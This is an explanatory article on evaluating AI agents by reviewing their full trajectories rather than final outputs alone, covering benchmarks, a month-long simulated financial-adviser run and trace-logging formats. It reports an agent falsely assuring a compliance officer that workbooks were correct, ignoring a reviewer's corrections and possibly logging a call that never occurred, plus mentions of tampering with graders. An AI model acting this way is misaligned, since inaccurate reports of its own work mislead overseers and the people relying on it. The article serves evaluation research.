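# Reviewing the full trajectory of AI agent runs: planning, file use, rework and coordination failures that final outputs hide

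## What grading the final output shows and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the results. Most evaluations of agents examine only the end product, for example whether the code passes its tests, whether the database holds the right booking, or whether a report meets a list of requirements. Trajectory review also examines the whole run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues for this practice because a single pass or fail mark leaves out the actions, tool calls and reasoning that led to it.

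Grading only the final output leaves out more of the run as tasks get longer. A small code repair may take six steps. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated about a month of office work on each of 1,000 artificial computers, and the average run took more than 2,000 turns and over eight hours.

### A short run, step by step

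OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a typical small task. Django, a framework for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in a line break, because the pattern that checked them used a dollar sign to mark the end of the name. The human developers replaced the dollar sign with a stricter marker. An agent's run on this task might go as follows:

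1. The agent searches the repository for "UsernameValidator" and gets back the path of one file.
2. It opens the file and finds two validators, one for ASCII names and one for Unicode names, with the same faulty pattern.
3. It runs a short script that submits a name with a line break at the end. Both validators accept the name, which confirms the bug.
4. It edits both patterns.
5. It runs the script again, together with the project's existing tests. The validators now reject the name and the tests pass.
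6. It ends the run and hands over the changed file.

Each item is one step, usually consisting of some reasoning, one action and its result. The trajectory is the ordered record of the whole run, which some writers call a trace, log or transcript. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) write it as a sequence (x₀, a₀, o₁), (x₁, a₁, o₂), …, xₙ, where xₜ is the history accumulated by turn t, aₜ is the tool call the agent chooses, and oₜ₊₁ is what the environment returns. In the Django run, a₀ is the search and o₁ is the file path. The sequence ends when the agent calls a designated finishing tool or reaches a turn limit.

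A model on its own answers one prompt and stops. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop to act in. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" only for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" for the loop that executes the model's calls. It also notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. In the broad sense, "scaffold" covers both. Any score measures the model and the scaffold together.

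The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends, which can differ from what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the Django run, an outcome grader would test the two changed lines but not the process that produced them.

### How outcome graders work

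SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that contains the Django task, grades agents with tests they can't see. Each of its 500 problems comes from a resolved issue in an open-source Python project. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the repair. After the run, the grader applies the agent's change and runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, along with regression tests that should pass both before and after the change. The attempt fails if any of these tests fails. OpenAI published this version in 2024, after expert engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and filtered out those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. The benchmark no longer separates the best models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a top score of 97.00% on September 1, 2026, and the company has stopped running the benchmark on new releases.

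Terminal-Bench extends the method to command-line work such as compiling code, configuring systems and training models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment) for the agent to work in, a test suite, and a reference solution showing one valid approach. In version 3.0 the Terminal-Bench team began copying the agent's finished files into a second container and testing them there, which blocks many ways of tampering with the grader. The files include database snapshots, formal proofs and musical scores. Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page gives a top score of 67.2%.

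Customer service tasks need a different check because they produce a changed record instead of a file. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), one language model plays a customer. The agent under test talks with it, follows a policy document and uses tools to look up and change database entries. The grader then compares the final database with an annotated goal state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that a correct sequence of tool calls defines the goal state, but the agent only has to reach an equivalent state. The benchmark also popularized pass^k, a measure of reliability that gives the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has a pass^3 of about 42%. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026), the latest in the family, has 375 tasks in airline, retail, telecom and banking settings.

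Documents rarely have one correct form, so evaluators grade them with a rubric, a list of requirements that usually carries points. A person can do the grading, or another language model can do it more cheaply. In a tutorial from Anthropic, an agent writes a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging electric cars. A separate grader fetches every cited page, searches it for the quotation, checks that the quotation supports the claim, and scores coverage against a seven-item checklist. The grader finds that the brief cites a press release when the rubric required a company's annual filing, and the writing agent then finds the right document. Model judges handle open-ended work better than fixed tests do, but their verdicts vary between runs, and evaluators have to calibrate them against human experts.

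### What outcome grading does well

Tests and database checks are fast, cheap and reproducible. They also score very different agents on the same scale. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Fable 5 passed 33.8% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4%, although Sol took more actions and used about half as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. Because the finished files remain after the run, evaluators can correct a faulty test and regrade old work without rerunning any agent.

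Outcome grading also leaves the agent free to choose its method. Anthropic found that checking for a prescribed sequence of tool calls was too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It generally recommends that designers "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took." Some defenders of outcome grading go further, arguing that any success counts, so an unforeseen shortcut is itself evidence of capability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that benchmarks are meant to predict behavior elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a quirk of the test environment predicts little. This objection is weaker for a one-off job whose result the user can check completely.

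In practice, the tests limit that freedom. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions not requested in the issue. The auditors chose hard problems, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty problems they found still make up about 82 of its 500 tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) tested the same problem experimentally by loosening the over-specific requirement in suspect tasks and regrading patches that had failed. Well over half of the regraded patches then passed.

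### Process against outcome

Process and outcome can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations. "Outcome" in the table means the grader's verdict.

| | Grader accepts the result | Grader rejects the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | The agent finds the cause of a bug in a few targeted steps, makes a minimal fix and verifies it | The agent repairs a diagram tool correctly, but the tests import a function whose name the issue never mentioned |
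| **Bad process** | The agent tries one similar edit after another, through repeated failed checks, until something works | The agent deletes an entire branch of the code repository and fails the task |

The two accepted runs come from *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which points out that both would be labeled "resolved". By its measure, about one in ten passing runs followed a poor process. The diagram tool case comes from OpenAI's audit. The deleted branch is an example from Kirgis and colleagues, who compare it with a run that fails because of a minor syntax error. Both of those runs score zero, though only the deletion would alarm the code's owner.

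Grading the final output shows whether an agent succeeded, but not what it did along the way. The grade may be enough for someone choosing between two finished patches, but anyone deciding whether to let an agent work on a live system also needs to know the steps it took, because intermediate actions have consequences there.

### Three kinds of hidden failure

The claim that final outputs hide failures runs together three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

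A *missed defect* is present in the output but not detected by the grader. Suppose the agent in the Django run had repaired only the ASCII validator, and the hidden tests had checked only that one. The remaining fault would be visible in the submitted file, but the tests would pass. Such defects are common in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of its tasks, targeting code that the old tests never exercised and plausible but wrong patches that they accepted. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place. *SWE-Proof* (2026) searched for tests that an agent's patch fails and the human developers' patch passes, and overturned 26.8% of passing patches. That figure may be somewhat high, because the method counts any difference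 in behavior from the human patch as an error, even if the issue allows either behavior.

A *process-only fault* is waste, luck or a broken rule that does not show in the output. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in their own benchmark, an agent can issue a return without the user's confirmation and still leave the database in the correct final state. OpenAI describes a Django task whose tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and in its written reasoning it recalled that the parameter appeared around version 4.1 of Django. The patch was correct, but the success was partly due to the model's memory of the project's later history, which was visible only in the reasoning.

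An *unexplained defect* is one that appears in the output, or at least in the score, without its cause. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational research. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader had penalized an answer of 96.12 because it expected 96.124991, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The original 42% could have come from a weak model, a faulty grader or a restrictive scaffold.

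Kirgis and colleagues found the same problem in the airline tasks of τ-bench. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks where stronger agents did relatively worse, had language models read the trajectories, and then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed: nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise comes from how they chose the tasks, since removing tasks that almost every agent fails will raise any average, but the diagnosis of the 25 flawed tasks does not depend on the size of the rise.

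A better outcome grader can help only with missed defects, but it can help with those a great deal. In SWE-Proof, the search for distinguishing tests lowered the average pass rate by 27.0 points when agents wrote a structured but informal specification, and by 0.1 points when they wrote a formal one for a computer to check their code against. Stricter tests carry a risk, because each added requirement is another chance to reject a sound solution like those in OpenAI's audit.

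Better output grading cannot detect process-only faults. If two runs end with identical files, any grader that takes only those files as input must give them the same mark. Evaluators can collect more, for instance by storing each customer's confirmation in the database, but they are then recording part of the process. For unexplained defects, a more detailed rubric can narrow down which requirement the work fails, but not the step where the problem began. A missing figure in a report looks the same whether the agent never opened the source file or opened it and misread the table.

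The distinction between judging results and judging steps comes from research on mathematical reasoning that predates today's agents. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome supervision, which rewards a model for the final answer alone, with process supervision, which rewards each step of the working. On school word problems the two methods produced similar rates of correct answers, but models trained on answers alone more often reached them through faulty steps. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2023 that, on harder competition problems, a reward model trained on step-by-step labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers. AgentBoard, a benchmark that Ma and colleagues published in 2024, applied a related idea to agents. It measures how far a run progressed towards its goal, so a run that fails near the end scores higher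 than one that never got started. The records needed for closer study have since become easier to obtain because the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench leaderboards have begun to release logs alongside their scores.

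## A worked review of one month of simulated office work

In April 2026, Ge and colleagues at Microsoft published a detailed review of one run from their office simulations, in which an agent plays a financial adviser for a month. The review covers the agent's plans, files and messages as well as the documents it delivered. The team argues that such reviews matter because the final files alone do not show many of the failures in long office tasks. This case only partly supports that claim, because most of the faults that lost the agent points are visible when someone compares the files with each other.

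### The simulated office

Each simulation starts from a short description of an invented person. Language models expand it into a detailed profile, plan the folders and files the person might keep, and then write the files. The models write each file after the files it depends on, so a downloaded forecast exists before the spreadsheet that uses it. On average, each of the 1,000 simulated computers held about 112 files before the simulated month and 197 after it.

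A setup agent then chooses about a month of work to suit the user. The adviser in the published case, Margaret Forsythe, had five deliverables. She had to update her firm's three model portfolios, prepare an investment plan for a wealthy new client, and finish a tool that signals when a portfolio needs rebalancing. She also had to give the firm two recommendations, one on alternative investments and one on screening shares for environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks.

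The setup agent also invents colleagues and clients, 5.5 per computer on average, and gives them private files that the working agent sees only if their owners share them. Some of this material contains traps. The working agent noticed that the new client's account statement gave two different figures for the share of foreign investments. It also caught the error when a junior colleague, as instructed, confused percentages with basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

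The working agent plays the user. At the start of each week, it writes a plan that lists the files to create, the sources to consult and the people to contact for each activity. It then carries out the plan in a separate session for each workday. It starts each session by reading its activity log, the current files and any new replies. At the end of the day, the simulation records new files, revisions and messages for the next session.

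Claude Opus 4.6 set up the simulations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work using the software kit for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent product. In an average run, weekly planning took only 63 of 2,272 turns and about 35 minutes of 8.59 hours.

### The rubric and the retrospective report

A rubric based on a single run may be too narrow, so Ge and colleagues ran the same setting five times. After each run, a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, inspected the final documents and drafted a rubric that took into account the objectives and the requirements the simulated colleagues had expressed. The team merged the five drafts into one rubric, and the judge scored the final documents against it. On a sample of 100 computers, most scores fell between 60% and 80%.

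The paper prints part of the rubric for the adviser's rebalancing tool. The full rubric has 55 items worth 176 points. Twenty-four of the items came from exchanges with colleagues and only six from the written specification. Some items require the judge to compare documents. One, worth five points, checks that the rebalancing thresholds are the same in the model, the memo that explains it and the quick guide for advisers. The rubric therefore covers more than a typical checklist for a single file, and the grade for the result reflects some of what happened during the run.

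Ge and colleagues generated a separate retrospective report for each simulation. It examines whether the final documents met the objectives and how the agent planned, searched the computer, used existing files, dealt with colleagues and revised its drafts. The adviser's report gives reasons for lost points, reviews the messages to each colleague, counts errors in the turn log and compares each week's plan with what the agent did. It ends with 12 recommendations. Ge and colleagues later condensed such reports into written guidance for other agents.

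### What went wrong in the adviser's month

The agent scored 605 of 846 points, or 71.5%.

| Deliverable | Score | Main faults in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Model portfolios | 127 of 168 (75.6%) | Portfolio weights differ between documents; the market outlook has 11 pages where the specification asked for 18 to 22 |
| New client's investment plan | 164 of 186 (88.2%) | Two promised analyses are missing; compliance approval was still pending at delivery |
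| Rebalancing tool | 97 of 166 (58.4%) | Three values stayed wrong after a colleague had corrected them; three documents give three different tax formulas |
| Alternative investments | 137 of 180 (76.1%) | Three documents name different commodity funds |
| ESG screening | 80 of 146 (54.8%) | The compliance memo and the supporting workbooks still contain old figures |

All five packages contain inconsistent figures. In the conservative model portfolio, large American companies make up 14% of the total in the spreadsheet, 20% in the slides, and 27.4% in both the final PDF and the memo to the firm's advisers. The growth portfolio has a more serious contradiction. The investment committee had voted to cut emerging-market shares from 12% to 10%. The spreadsheet and slides show this cut, but the PDF and memo show a rise from 10% to 11.1%. An adviser who followed the memo would tell clients the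 opposite of what the committee decided.

The agent received corrections to the rebalancing tool but did not apply them. On Day 17 of the 20 working days, Sandra Okonkwo, the simulated colleague who reviewed the tool, found three wrong correlations in a workbook that tests portfolios against past crises, and two faults in the quick guide. She supplied the right values and told the agent not to submit the workbook to the committee with the old ones. The agent changed nothing. On Day 19 it sent her a message with no text, and she replied that she assumed it had made the corrections. The tool lost 15 points for the three wrong values and another 10 for the faults in the guide.

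The harm came from leaving the cells unchanged on Days 17 and 18. The report calls the empty message the most damaging communication failure in the run, but the committee was due to meet on Day 18, and the message went out too late to affect what the committee received. The agent also had until Day 20 to repair the version it finally handed over.

The message to Okonkwo was one of ten blank messages among the 40 the agent sent. Two went out on Day 14, three on Day 15, two on Day 18 and three on Day 19. They went to six of the seven simulated contacts, including three to James Whitfield, the compliance officer.

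On Day 10 the agent had also falsely assured Whitfield in writing that the ESG workbooks "have always used the correct ESG Risk Rating thresholds." The workbooks contained thresholds from an older rating scale that ran in the opposite direction. Whitfield later approved the recommendation, and his approval appears on the cover of the final PDF.

### Plan and execution week by week

For the first two weeks, the agent kept to its plans. In Week 1 it carried out every planned activity, including getting the new market forecasts and checking the junior colleague's data. In Week 2 it built all three portfolio models and delivered two of them on Day 7, two days ahead of schedule.

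The gap first appeared in Week 3. Okonkwo approved the core of the rebalancing model on Day 11, but the market outlook was about half its planned length, the agent applied the ESG corrections to only some of the files, and the first five blank messages went out.

The plan for Week 4 set aside time for final corrections, the committee presentation and packaging. The agent produced the final documents, but the report lists eight jobs the agent left undone, including Okonkwo's corrections, the updates to the ESG workbooks and compliance memo, and the reconciliation of the portfolio weights. On Day 12, Whitfield had supplied exact wording for a fee disclosure, but the document still has a bracketed placeholder where that wording belongs. On the last day, the agent packaged the files without checking them against each other.

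One fault may have started much earlier than the report suggests. The client's investment plan needed Whitfield's approval before delivery. The paper prints an excerpt from the agent's Day 3 activity log, in which the agent scheduled the client's review meeting for January 29 and Whitfield's compliance review for February 6, a week after the simulated month ended. The agent delivered the package without approval and lost four points for it. The paper does not state whether the log and the report come from the same run, out of the five. If they do, the agent made the scheduling error in a week whose execution the report rates as excellent.

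### Which faults needed the trajectory

The adviser's run contains missed defects, process-only faults and unexplained defects.

| Finding | What the final files show | What the trajectory adds | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent portfolio weights | The contradiction between documents | When each version arose and what the committee had decided | Missed defect, if the grader reads each file separately |
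| Okonkwo's corrections not applied | Wrong values, if the grader has her data | She had supplied the right values three days before the end | Unexplained defect |
| Ten blank messages | Nothing | The messages themselves | Process-only fault |
| False assurance to Whitfield | Old thresholds in the workbooks | The agent had told him that they were correct | Process-only fault, next to a visible defect |

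The judge scored the final documents, so the 241 lost points mostly reflect faults that it could find there. By the report's estimate, inconsistent figures account for about 80 to 100 of them. A grader who opened one document at a time would miss many of these inconsistencies, but a better outcome rubric would fix that, and Ge and colleagues had one. The files can show that two documents disagree, but not always which one is right. To know that the cut in emerging markets was correct, the judge needed the committee's decision, which it received through the simulated colleagues.

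*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark, confirms that file inspection can catch this type of fault. It gave seven agents 11 professional projects, divided into 150 subtasks in which the agents had to build on their own earlier files. Its rubrics contain 313 criteria for consistency between files. In one financial review, the client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent wrote the new amount in a change note but left the old one in the schedule that fed the calculations. The adviser's ESG package has the same fault, with new figures in the text and old ones in the supporting workbooks.

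In an audit project, all seven agents responded directly to the reviewers' comments, but only four carried the changes through to the other affected files. Liu and colleagues found such failures by inspecting saved files. They also note that consistent files are not necessarily correct, since several can repeat the same unsupported figure.

The Day 17 exchange about Okonkwo's corrections shows that the agent had the right numbers and an explicit warning. A rule that it must apply a reviewer's corrections before doing anything else would therefore be more useful than better data or a more careful first draft, which someone who saw only the three wrong numbers in the files might recommend.

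The activity log may also show where one of the errors came from. On Day 3 the agent noted from Okonkwo's files that the correlation between shares and bonds was +0.45 in early 2020 and +0.62 in 2022, but the faulty workbook gives +0.45 for 2022. If the log belongs to this run, the agent probably copied the 2020 figure by mistake. The report does not mention this cause.

The blank messages are the clearest support for the paper's claim, because a reviewer could not find them by inspecting the delivered files. Their effect on the score is uncertain. The report estimates an "indirect impact" of 15 to 20 points, but the rubric does not measure this, and uncorrected errors would have lost some of those points anyway. In a real firm, sending three empty messages to a compliance officer would matter regardless of the score.

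Reviewers also need the message record to detect the false assurance. A reader of the final PDF sees Whitfield's approval but cannot tell that he had received a false statement about the workbooks. The evidence does not show whether the statement influenced him, and the report does not establish whether the agent opened the workbooks before writing to him. A record of file reads could show whether the agent made a careless claim without opening them or contradicted what it had just read.

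Ge and colleagues do not measure how many failures can be detected only with the trajectory. They could, for example, give one judge the final files alone and another judge the files and the trajectory, and compare the faults each finds. The paper reports no such comparison, so its evidence for the word "many" is examples like this one.

### How far to trust the report

The weakest part of the report is its explanation of the blank messages. It says they strongly suggest an agent running low on planning capacity or on context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This is an untested guess, and the simulation's set-up makes it less likely. Each workday was a new session, so the text of the first two weeks did not automatically carry over into the third, although a busy day could still have filled a session. Claude Code also compacts long conversations to save space, according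 to Anthropic's developer guidance. On Day 17, between the two clusters of blank messages, the agent still sent the firm's chief investment officer an ordinary message with figures in it.

Other causes are possible. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* explains that a Claude model sometimes returns an empty reply because it treats its turn as finished, typically just after a tool result. A limit on reply length can also cut off a tool call. Nothing shows that either happened here. Each reply from the model carries a code for why it stopped, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards a full context window has its own code. If the simulation kept these codes, a reviewer might have found the cause by checking them for the ten messages.

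The report mentions a technical failure as one possible reason for the Day 19 message. But its last recommendation is that agents reserve context and planning capacity for the final week, which would not help if the fault lay in the software that sent the messages.

Some of the report's numbers also conflict. Its account of Okonkwo's corrections gives the right value for one correlation as +0.18, but its recommendations give it as -0.18. An agent that followed the recommendation would replace a small error with a larger one. Okonkwo's data file should show which sign is correct.

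The report also lists 213 errors in 5,114 turns, but the longest of the 1,000 runs in the paper's statistics had 3,248 turns. The log may store each tool result as a separate entry, which would roughly double the number of turns counted. The stated error rate of 4.2% would then be a share of log entries, and the share of turns with an error could be about twice as high.

The scoring also has problems. The report attributes most of the 241 lost points to inconsistent documents, but its own estimate for these is 80 to 100 points, only 33% to 41% of the total. The losses it itemizes add up to about 180 points, which leaves about a quarter of the total unexplained. The agent loses five points under each of two items for the same outdated compliance memo.

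The rubric for the rebalancing tool totals 176 points in the body of the paper and 166 in the report, so the two totals probably come from different versions. The report's version has three items for the errors that Okonkwo found on Day 17, which another run of the same month might not have contained. Merging five drafts was meant to prevent a rubric from being tied to one run.

Ge and colleagues do not describe any human check of these reports. Liu and colleagues checked their automated judge, but only on the final documents of one agent in three projects. Experts agreed with it on 446 of 478 decisions (93.3%). Those decisions were about whether a document meets a requirement, which is easier to judge than why an agent failed, and the agreement rate does not carry over to a different judge assessing a month of activity.

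A reader can verify many of the adviser report's findings because they name a file and the conflicting values in it. The report's causal explanations are harder to check because it cites days and documents but no individual turns. The report also relies partly on an activity log that the agent wrote about its own work. The log for Day 3 records a 45-minute committee meeting and an hour-long call with the client, and the report rates the call as well executed. But the paper describes contact with the simulated colleagues only through messages and shared files, so the agent may have written notes on a conversation that never took place. The record of messages sent and received would show what the client told the agent.

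## Recording the steps of a run and comparing them with the plan

The review of the adviser's month left some questions open because it lacked evidence such as a list of the files the agent had opened. Reviewers can rarely recover such details after a run, so whoever runs the agent has to decide beforehand what to save.

### What a reviewable record holds

| Part of the record | What a reviewer can check with it |
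|---|---|
| Requirements of the task, including standing instructions and policies | Whether a step was compulsory, forbidden or left to the agent |
| Plans, in every version | What the agent meant to do at the time, and when that changed |
| Actions with their full arguments | Which file the agent opened, or which test it ran |
| Complete results | Whether the agent had seen an error or a correct figure before it acted |
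| File versions before and after each change | What an edit did, and whether a later step undid it |
| Messages to and from people and other agents | What the agent learned from others and what it told them |
| Timestamps | The order of events in parallel sessions, and any long delays |

A log that omits the arguments of tool calls may show that the agent ran tests but not which ones. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent that intends to run the tests for a bug but runs unrelated ones, sees them pass and wrongly concludes that it has fixed the bug.

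Reviewers can often rebuild a file from the edit commands in the log, since each command contains the old and new text. This fails when the agent runs a script that rewrites files, because the log then holds the command but not the changes it made. Saving a snapshot of the working folder after each step preserves those changes.

### Trace formats and their gaps

The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) is designed specifically for agent runs. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes each trajectory as a JSON file, which is structured text that programs can read. The file names the agent, its version and its model, then lists numbered steps. Each step has a timestamp and a source (the user, the agent or the system). An agent's step can also contain its message, reasoning, tool calls with arguments, the results, and the tokens and money spent.

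In Harbor's example, a user asks for the price of Alphabet shares. In its first step, the agent calls the "financial_search" tool with the arguments "GOOGL" and "price". The result, $185.35, includes the call's identifier, so a reviewer can match calls to results even when an agent makes several calls at once. Harbor's software produces ATIF files for six agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands.

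Harbor also provides a validator that checks the numbering, the timestamps and the links between calls and results. A file can pass these checks even if some of the reasoning is missing, as it is from the last step of the share-price example. The format is still changing. Harbor's page describes version 1.4, NVIDIA's export tool writes version 1.7, and *atif*, an independent Python package on PyPI, implements version 1.8.

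OpenTelemetry is a more general standard for monitoring software. It represents a run as a tree of spans, which are timed operations with names and attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. An engineer can therefore see an agent's steps in the same trace as the database queries those steps trigger. The conventions still have "Development" status, and in May 2026 the database company Greptime (2026) reported that they had no public timeline for a stable version.

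These traces may not include the list of tools available to the agent, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* marks as "Opt-In". Without that list, a reviewer cannot tell whether an agent ignored its planning tool or never had one.

Converting and shortening logs creates further gaps:

- **Missing instructions.** When Harbor converts an ATIF file into another agent's own format, the conversion may omit system messages, images and details specific to the first agent, according to Harbor's guide to loading trajectories. The system message often contains the plan that the developers told the agent to follow.
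- **Missing files.** Loading a trajectory in either format does not restore the files in the agent's working environment, so evaluators have to save them separately.
- **Hidden reasoning.** Some model providers return reasoning only as encrypted blocks, which a reviewer cannot read. The compact format that the agent company Letta (2026) published in July drops these blocks.
- **Truncated results.** On a sample of Codex sessions, Letta's format used about half as many tokens as the original logs. Cutting long tool results as well reduced the original total by a factor of 5.4. This makes logs cheaper for a model to read, but the discarded text may include the error message that the agent overlooked.
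- **Summarized context.** A sample ATIF file in the code repository of the programming language Go includes a step in which the system summarized the conversation so far and handed over the summary. After such a step, the agent may no longer have a figure that it read earlier, even though the figure is still in the log.

### Labeling each step

Complete logs are too long to read in bulk. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports that 3,973 logs from coding agents averaged 35,664 lines and about three million characters each. Labeling each step with its purpose gives reviewers a much shorter sequence that they can compare with a plan.

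Labeling a step requires more than the name of the tool. An agent that reads a test file before editing anything is finding out how the code should behave. If it reads the same file after an edit, it is probably checking its work. Terminal commands are even more ambiguous, because agents use the terminal to search, edit and test. When Sahoo and colleagues gave every terminal command the same label, 70% to 80% of the steps in their reference runs fell into one category.

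The AgentLens system uses four labels for the steps of a run. *Exploration* covers searching, reading files and listing folders. *Implementation* means creating or editing source files, and *verification* includes running tests, checking errors and rereading edited files. *Orchestration* covers bookkeeping and steps that contain only reasoning.

Seven rules assign these labels in a fixed order, without a language model. The first four depend only on the type of tool and cover search tools, validation tools, source edits and orchestration tools. The other three handle ambiguous cases, based on whether the agent has already edited source code, whether the file is a test, and whether the agent changed that file earlier. For terminal commands, they also match patterns in the command text. Inspection commands such as "grep" and "cat" always count as exploration, even after an edit. So when an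 agent rereads a file it edited, the rules label the step as verification if it uses a reading tool, but as exploration if it uses "cat".

To test the labels, Sahoo and colleagues sampled 200 distinct steps across tools and phases. Five software engineers and two language models labeled each one. Agreement among the seven, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.933. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

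κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the average share of annotator pairs that chose the same label, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance from how often each label occurs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

At least two-thirds of the annotators agreed on 192 of the 200 steps, and the rules matched the consensus on 180 of those (93.8%). This figure excludes the eight steps on which people and models disagreed most. Counting those as errors would lower it to 90%. Only eight of the steps were labeled implementation, so the study provides little evidence about that label.

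In Sahoo and colleagues' results for each label, the rules found 54 of the 55 verification steps but also labeled nine other steps as verification, at least seven of which the annotators had called exploration. A reviewer who uses these labels to find runs without verification would therefore miss some of them. The paper describes the opposite error, explaining that the rules were cautious and sometimes labeled a read after an edit as exploration when the annotators considered it verification.

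### From a log to a string of phases

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, turn the whole log into a graph, which they call a Graphectory. (This is a different team from the one behind DeliverBench.) The conversion has five stages:

1. The program splits compound commands into separate actions.
2. It creates one node for each distinct action, defined by its type and arguments. If the agent repeats an action exactly, the program adds the new step number to the existing node, so repetition appears as a loop.
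3. It connects the nodes with two kinds of edges. Temporal edges follow the order of the actions, and structural edges run from a folder to a file and from a file to a block of code.
4. It labels each action as localization (L), patching (P) or validation (V). Actions that fit none of these, such as submitting the result, are "general".
5. It writes the letters in order of time and leaves out the general actions. A subscript shows how many actions in a row belong to the same phase.

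The graph is G = (V, TE ⊎ SE), where V is the set of nodes (not the validation phase) and TE and SE are the sets of temporal and structural edges. The graph has no separate nodes for the agent's reasoning, because Liu and colleagues found that reasoning hard to divide into distinct units.

As in AgentLens, the label can depend on what the agent has already done:

| Action | Before the first patch | After the first patch |
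|---|---|---|
| Create or edit a source file | P | P |
| Create or edit a test file | L | V |
| Search or read a test file | L | V |
| Search or read a source file | L | L |
| Run a script or tests | L | V |

Running a test before the first patch counts as localization because it helps to reproduce the bug. Some of these rules conflict with those of AgentLens. Printing a test file with "cat" after an edit is validation under these rules but exploration in AgentLens. Rereading an edited source file is localization under these rules but can be verification in AgentLens. The same log can therefore contain a final check under one scheme but not the other.

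Two passing runs on a Django task produced almost the same patch, but the method shows that they took different steps. Both used the SWE-agent scaffold. With the model Devstral Small, the agent found the right file, wrote a test that reproduced the bug, and made five edits, of which the last two were failed repeats. It then reread the file, edited it again and ran its test, giving the string L₅P₅LPV. With DeepSeek-V3, the agent took six steps to find the file, made one edit, thought about edge cases and submitted. Its string is L₆P, with no V because it never ran a test.

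### Checking compliance with a plan

SWE-agent instructs the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the error, edit the source, run tests and consider edge cases. Liu and colleagues reduce this plan to localization (L), then patching (P), then validation (V). A run complies if it follows this order, though it may return to an earlier phase. For example, L₅P₅LPV complies even though it returns to localization after patching, but L₆P does not comply because it has no validation.

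The Django username bug can illustrate the three basic cases:

- **LPV complies.** The agent finds the faulty validators, runs a script that confirms the bug, corrects both patterns, and runs the script and tests again. The full string is L₃PV.
- **PLV reorders the phases.** The agent guesses the fault from the issue text and edits the file immediately. Only then does it look at the surrounding code, after which it runs the tests.
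- **LPL skips validation.** The agent finds the validators, edits them, rereads the file and submits without running anything.

All three runs could produce the same patch, but the LPL violation is more serious than the PLV violation because nothing in the LPL run would catch a mistake. In the PLV run, the tests would probably expose a bad guess.

A V shows only that the agent performed a validation action. The test may have failed or had nothing to do with the bug, so a reviewer also needs the action's arguments and result. A run such as LPVP can satisfy a rule that allows returns to earlier phases even though the agent never tested its last edit. A stricter check would require a V after the final P.

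Three letters also cannot represent a detailed plan. OpenHands tells its model to reproduce the problem with a script before fixing it, but searching the code and running that script both count as L. A run could skip the script and still be recorded as LPV. The method allows other sets of labels, so an evaluator could give reproduction its own letter. Office work would need different phases, and for plans like the adviser's weekly ones, it may be simpler to check each planned item separately.

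### What the phases show in 4,000 runs

Liu and colleagues applied the method to SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four models, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The automated analysis of these 4,000 runs took less than four minutes. The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral Small and Claude Sonnet 4, all much weaker than current ones.

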